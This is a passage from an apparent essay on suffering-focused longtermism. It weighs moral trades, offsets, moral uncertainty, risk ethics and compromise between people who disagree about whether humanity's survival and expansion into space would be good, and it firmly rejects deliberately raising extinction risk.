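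Gloor similarly thinks that people who work against extinction, which may be harmful on downside-focused views, should offset some of the expected harm by funding targeted work on s-risks, for instance in AI safety. The offset does not have to be part of the same project. Earlier figures imply that fully preventing the largest engineered pandemics would raise expected harm by about 1.3%. A foundation that achieved a hundredth of that prevention would need to fund s-risk work that cuts expected harm by 0.013% to offset the harm fully. This would cost $13 million if $1 million buys a cut of 0.001%, and $130 million if it buys a tenth as much. Nobody has a reliable figure for this, so a foundation could easily fund far too small an offset and believe it was enough.

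Trades can benefit both sides without anyone having to compare moral views. Suppose an upside-focused foundation has $10 million. On its own scale, it values spending the money on refuges at 100 and on preventing AI takeover at 90. A suffering-focused donor rates the same options at −30 and +20. The donor has $2 million to spend on one of two projects. The donor's favourite is worth 10 to the donor and nothing to the foundation, while the other is worth 5 to the donor and 15 to the foundation.

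If each side chooses its favourite, the foundation gets 100 and the donor −20, but if both switch, the foundation gets 105 and the donor 25. The donor doesn't need to persuade the foundation that refuges are bad, or even that suffering deserves extra weight. But the donor could exaggerate their dislike of refuges to get a better deal, so trades like this work best between people who know and trust each other.

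### Accepting a cost for the sake of others

Even without a specific deal, a pessimist may accept some outcomes that are bad by their own values. Gloor thinks people should give more weight to interventions that are good by other people's values, and less to those that are bad by them, depending on how many people or potential allies hold those values. One argument for this is that we should choose as if we were setting a policy for everyone in a similar position. If every group ignores what the others care about, each may lose more from the others' projects than it gains from its own.

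Survival especially deserves this kind of consideration because upside-focused longtermists want it for the sake of the distant future, and most other people want it for themselves, their families and their communities. Gloor therefore thinks that reducing extinction risk can be part of a fair compromise even if it does some harm on a downside-focused view. He notes that the case is weaker for efforts to make recovery more likely many generations after a collapse, because the people who wanted to avoid the disaster would be dead by then. A pessimist who refuses to fund such efforts therefore harms other people's interests less than one who refuses to support prevention.

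Moral uncertainty may also lead a pessimist to accept a cost, but how large a cost depends on how they handle the uncertainty. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a view on which a project is worth −10, and 20% confident in a view on which it is worth +100. If they average the two values, weighted by confidence, they get +12 and should support the project. But if the project is worth −100 on the first view, the average is −60. DiGiovanni points out that the stakes grow with population on views that add up suffering, just as they do on views that add up happiness. There is no agreed way to put the two kinds of view on a common scale.

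Gloor gives more weight to an imagined parliament, in which each moral view has seats in proportion to one's confidence in it and the delegates bargain. The delegates for the first view would hold 80% of the seats and could block the project unless the others offered something in return. Under this method, a view can't win merely because it implies that more is at stake. The method also leads back to safeguards and trades, since the delegates would bargain over those.

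For agents who think survival is bad, the downside of cooperating depends on how much it could raise the chance of survival. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* asked whether it was better to put extra effort into reducing the chance of extinction or into improving futures in which we survive. "Extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a future in which AI outlived humanity would not count. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill guessed there was a 1–5% chance this century of an event after which all such life would eventually die out. Another participant thought extinction in this sense was much less than 1% likely this century.

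If MacAskill is right and civilisation would otherwise have an 80% chance of expanding, removing this risk entirely would raise the probability of expansion by 0.8–4 percentage points. A project that removed a thousandth of the risk would add at most 0.004 points. A pessimist may still see this as a vast amount of added suffering, but it would be a small fraction of the suffering they already expect, and a modest concession from others could make up for it.

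Agents can cooperate on survival without cooperating on expansion. At the symposium, MacAskill described a future in which a very large population lives extremely well, with war in the past and nature restored, but never leaves the solar system. Civilisation ends in about five billion years, along with the Sun's red giant phase. About 10²² stars are within reach, so for someone who values happy lives in direct proportion to their number, this future achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill finds this verdict very hard to accept. Gloor replied that the scenario appeals to him because it gives existing people continuity, and that many people do not have goals that need vast resources.

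Pessimists and many other people could agree to aim for something like this, with pessimists helping to protect humanity in return for limits on settlement. Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, an 80% chance of expanding. If an agreement raised the chance of survival to 91% and lowered the chance that survivors expand to 79%, the overall probability of expansion would fall slightly, from 72% to 71.9%. But the limits would have to last, and Gloor has elsewhere doubted that a small paradise would stay small, since the technology needed to keep it safe for millions of years could probably also make it enormous. People who want the largest possible happy population would have little reason to agree, because they would give up nearly everything they hope for.

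### Declining to help

If no version of a project, safeguard or trade is good enough, an agent can leave the project to others, which is easier because there are many of them. Participants in the symposium broadly agreed that more people will work to prevent extinction than to improve the distant future in other ways. To illustrate this, MacAskill noted that US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He does not expect governments to spend this much, but thinks the figure shows large hidden demand for protection.

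Tremlett doubted that the number is very informative here, because officials designed it for far smaller trade-offs. Even so, one suffering-focused donor's refusal to fund vaccines will probably make little difference to whether humanity survives, and the same money might achieve much more in a neglected area. For example, MacAskill expects work on how to use resources beyond the solar system to stay neglected even if people come to see the problem as pressing. He admits that such work may look hopeless at first. Work on AI takeover once seemed hopeless to him too, but years of research and new organisations made it more practical.

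Mogensen, who was also on the panel, was less confident that improvements in values and institutions would last. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. A pessimist who agrees with Mogensen should expect less from improving values and institutions, but still has no reason to fund a project they think is harmful.

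Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, opened the question to everyone on the forum, and two commenters debated how far a pessimist should go. John Salter wrote that the far future looked bad on average, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked why Salter did not work to increase the risk. Colbourn thought it would be odd if doing nothing were best when so much was at stake either way. Salter answered that increasing the risk would be hard without breaking good rules of thumb, such as not lying and not killing people.

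Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, then suggested a middle course, in which a pessimist could argue openly that reducing extinction risk is harmful or that its value is very unclear. Persuading people to stop doing something you think is harmful does not seem to break any good rule. It is also quite different from sabotage, because listeners can examine your reasons and reject them. For example, a pessimist on a grant committee could explain their view and abstain from the vote, but inventing a technical flaw in a vaccine project to get it rejected would be dishonest.

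Arguing openly also has drawbacks. The same week, the forum user jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to holding the debate in public at all. He argued that few interventions differ predictably in whether they promote survival or quality, so settling the question would change little, and that weighing extinction against other losses in public could alienate most people who are trying to do good. His first claim goes too far, since refuges and rules against painful training methods for digital minds differ a good deal in this respect. His second is a sensible reason for pessimists to talk mainly about the projects they support and to avoid campaigning against vaccines.

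### Reasons not to raise extinction risk

Colbourn's question deserves a fuller answer than Salter gave. An agent who cared only about the probability of extinction, and thought lowering it was bad, would have to conclude that raising it was good. Tomasik, Gloor and DiGiovanni all reject this inference, though each has serious doubts about the value of ordinary efforts to prevent extinction.

Tomasik thinks suffering reducers should probably oppose catastrophes whenever doing so requires very little of them, even if catastrophes turned out to improve the distant future, because other people care so much about preventing them. Gloor likewise tells downside-focused altruists not to increase extinction risks and to find more cooperative ways of reducing harm. His two-part morality includes respect for other people's goals, which also counts against causing extinction.

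DiGiovanni, one of the critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, adds that any attempt to raise extinction risk, even a nonviolent one, would badly damage the cause of reducing suffering, though violence would do the most damage. Few people would listen to advocates for digital minds if they associated such advocacy with plots against humanity. If the world missed out on a 1% cut in the harm of expansion as a result, a pessimist would consider that as bad as a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the probability of expansion.

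DiGiovanni also warns that acts meant to raise extinction risk may cause catastrophes that leave survivors. On the figures used for recovery aid, a disaster with a 90% chance of leaving survivors who rebuild would raise expected harm in the distant future by about 3%, on top of the deaths and misery it caused. A higher chance of extinction could reverse that result, so the case for refusing to cause such a disaster should not rest on this calculation alone. Nobody could responsibly use the calculation to justify an attack either, because a new guess about whether another species would replace us is enough to change the verdict, as with the pandemic figures, and extinction cannot be undone once better estimates arrive.

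Moral uncertainty gives a much stronger reason not to cause extinction than to work on preventing it. DiGiovanni notes that most duty-based theories would strongly condemn deliberately raising the risk, but would treat not working to reduce it much like not giving as much as you can to the best charity. A pessimist who gives these theories even modest credence therefore has good reason not to raise the risk, and can still spend all their effort on making the future less cruel.

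### Who should have to justify the risk

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, in effect shifts the burden of justification from pessimists who withhold support for survival to people who favor it. He starts from the ethics of risk, which studies when we may expose others to danger, rather than from utilitarianism or any other general theory. He also assumes that exposing others to danger always needs a justification, and that it isn't enough for other people to gain more than the victims would lose.

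Imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is extreme, when the people exposed haven't consented, when someone else gets the benefit, or when the person who decides is the one who gains. Knutsson gives special weight to risks taken for a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad. Driving a little too fast may be justified to get a badly injured passenger treatment that would prevent chronic pain, but it would be wrong to endanger pedestrians in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

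He thinks expansion for the sake of new happy lives has all of these faults. It could lead to more intense and widespread suffering than any so far, and future beings can't consent to the risk. The happy beings in a good future would almost certainly be different individuals from the victims in a bad one, so the victims wouldn't have had a chance of the benefit. Creating happy lives provides a benefit without preventing harm, because nobody suffers from not having been created. Some of the decision-makers may also gain a sense of purpose from a grand cosmic project, while others bear the danger.

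Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least do not increase it. Preventing great wars, improving people's moral character and some forms of AI safety may qualify. For an agent who cares only about severe suffering, this limit is close to the break-even condition. But Knutsson treats it as a limit on what everyone may do, including people who would accept more suffering in exchange for more happiness.

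The argument is strongest against efforts meant mainly to create a vast future population. It is less convincing against efforts to save people already alive, since preventing their deaths is not a pure benefit. A vaccine programme looks more like the drive to hospital, which Knutsson allows even though it puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. He accepts that the deaths in an extinction matter as much as those in any other involuntary mass death, and that ten billion deaths are worse than ten million. But he points out that working to prevent extinction may not be the best way to prevent deaths. A donor who wants to save lives could fund treatments for common diseases instead, probably with less effect on whether humanity expands.

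Whether a combined project passes his test depends on how we read the test. In the earlier example, an intervention with safeguards lowers total expected harm by 0.5% but makes expansion 1% more likely. It passes if we count overall risk. But some of those who would suffer in the added futures would never have existed otherwise, and they could reasonably ask why helping others justified their suffering. Taken strictly, this complaint would rule out almost everything, because saving any life or having any child exposes somebody to new risks. Knutsson treats the considerations as obstacles that a good enough reason can overcome, and counting overall risk fits that view better.

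Deliberately raising extinction risk is also wrong under the same ethics. It would expose billions of people to death without their consent, mainly for the benefit of others. The aim would be to prevent suffering rather than to provide a pure benefit, but all the other objections would still apply. A pessimist who accepts the argument therefore has reason to oppose reckless efforts to promote expansion, but the argument doesn't justify attacking the people who make them.

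### Helping the victims of aggression

Knutsson suggests that people who worry about s-risks should help current victims of wars of aggression or revenge, in ways that make them more resilient and better able to defend themselves. This would relieve suffering now. It might also make aggression less rewarding and strengthen norms against it, which could prevent the large conflicts he considers among the most important risk factors for astronomical suffering.

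The proposal also makes survival more likely, and Knutsson himself counts lower extinction risk among its advantages. To check whether the benefits outweigh this side effect, we can reuse the figures for the treaty between rival states. They assume a 10% chance of a war that would end civilisation 10% of the time and otherwise raise the chance of an AI race from 40% to 60%. If the help makes war 0.1 percentage points less likely, the probability of expansion rises by about 0.008 percentage points, and harm must fall by about 0.010% to compensate. The lower chance of war cuts harm by about 0.013%, which is barely enough. It would not be enough if the war would end civilisation 15% of the time.

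Stronger norms against aggression could matter much more. If they also lower the chance of a peacetime race from 40% to 39.9%, expected harm falls by about 0.07%, more than twenty times the reduction from preventing the war alone. The project would then stay beneficial even if a war were more likely to cause extinction. A norm against revenge may also make people less likely to build AI systems that carry out threats out of spite, which would improve the future even if war between states was never likely.

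The effects of defensive aid are uncertain. Sending weapons to a country under attack might draw in other powers and make a wider war more likely, at least for a time. A pessimist who wants to limit these risks could instead fund medical care and shelter for civilians. That would change the balance of power less, but it would also do less to discourage the next attack.

Knutsson also describes ways to help that hardly affect who exists, such as treating chronic joint pain in older people, preventing the abuse of animals who would be alive anyway, and curing painful but non-lethal diseases in wild animals. Such work hardly affects the chances of survival, and its benefits do not depend on a long chain of events. But it may do little for beings who might one day live in space, so an agent who thinks most suffering lies in the distant future would have to accept a smaller possible benefit in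 exchange for greater confidence that the work does good.
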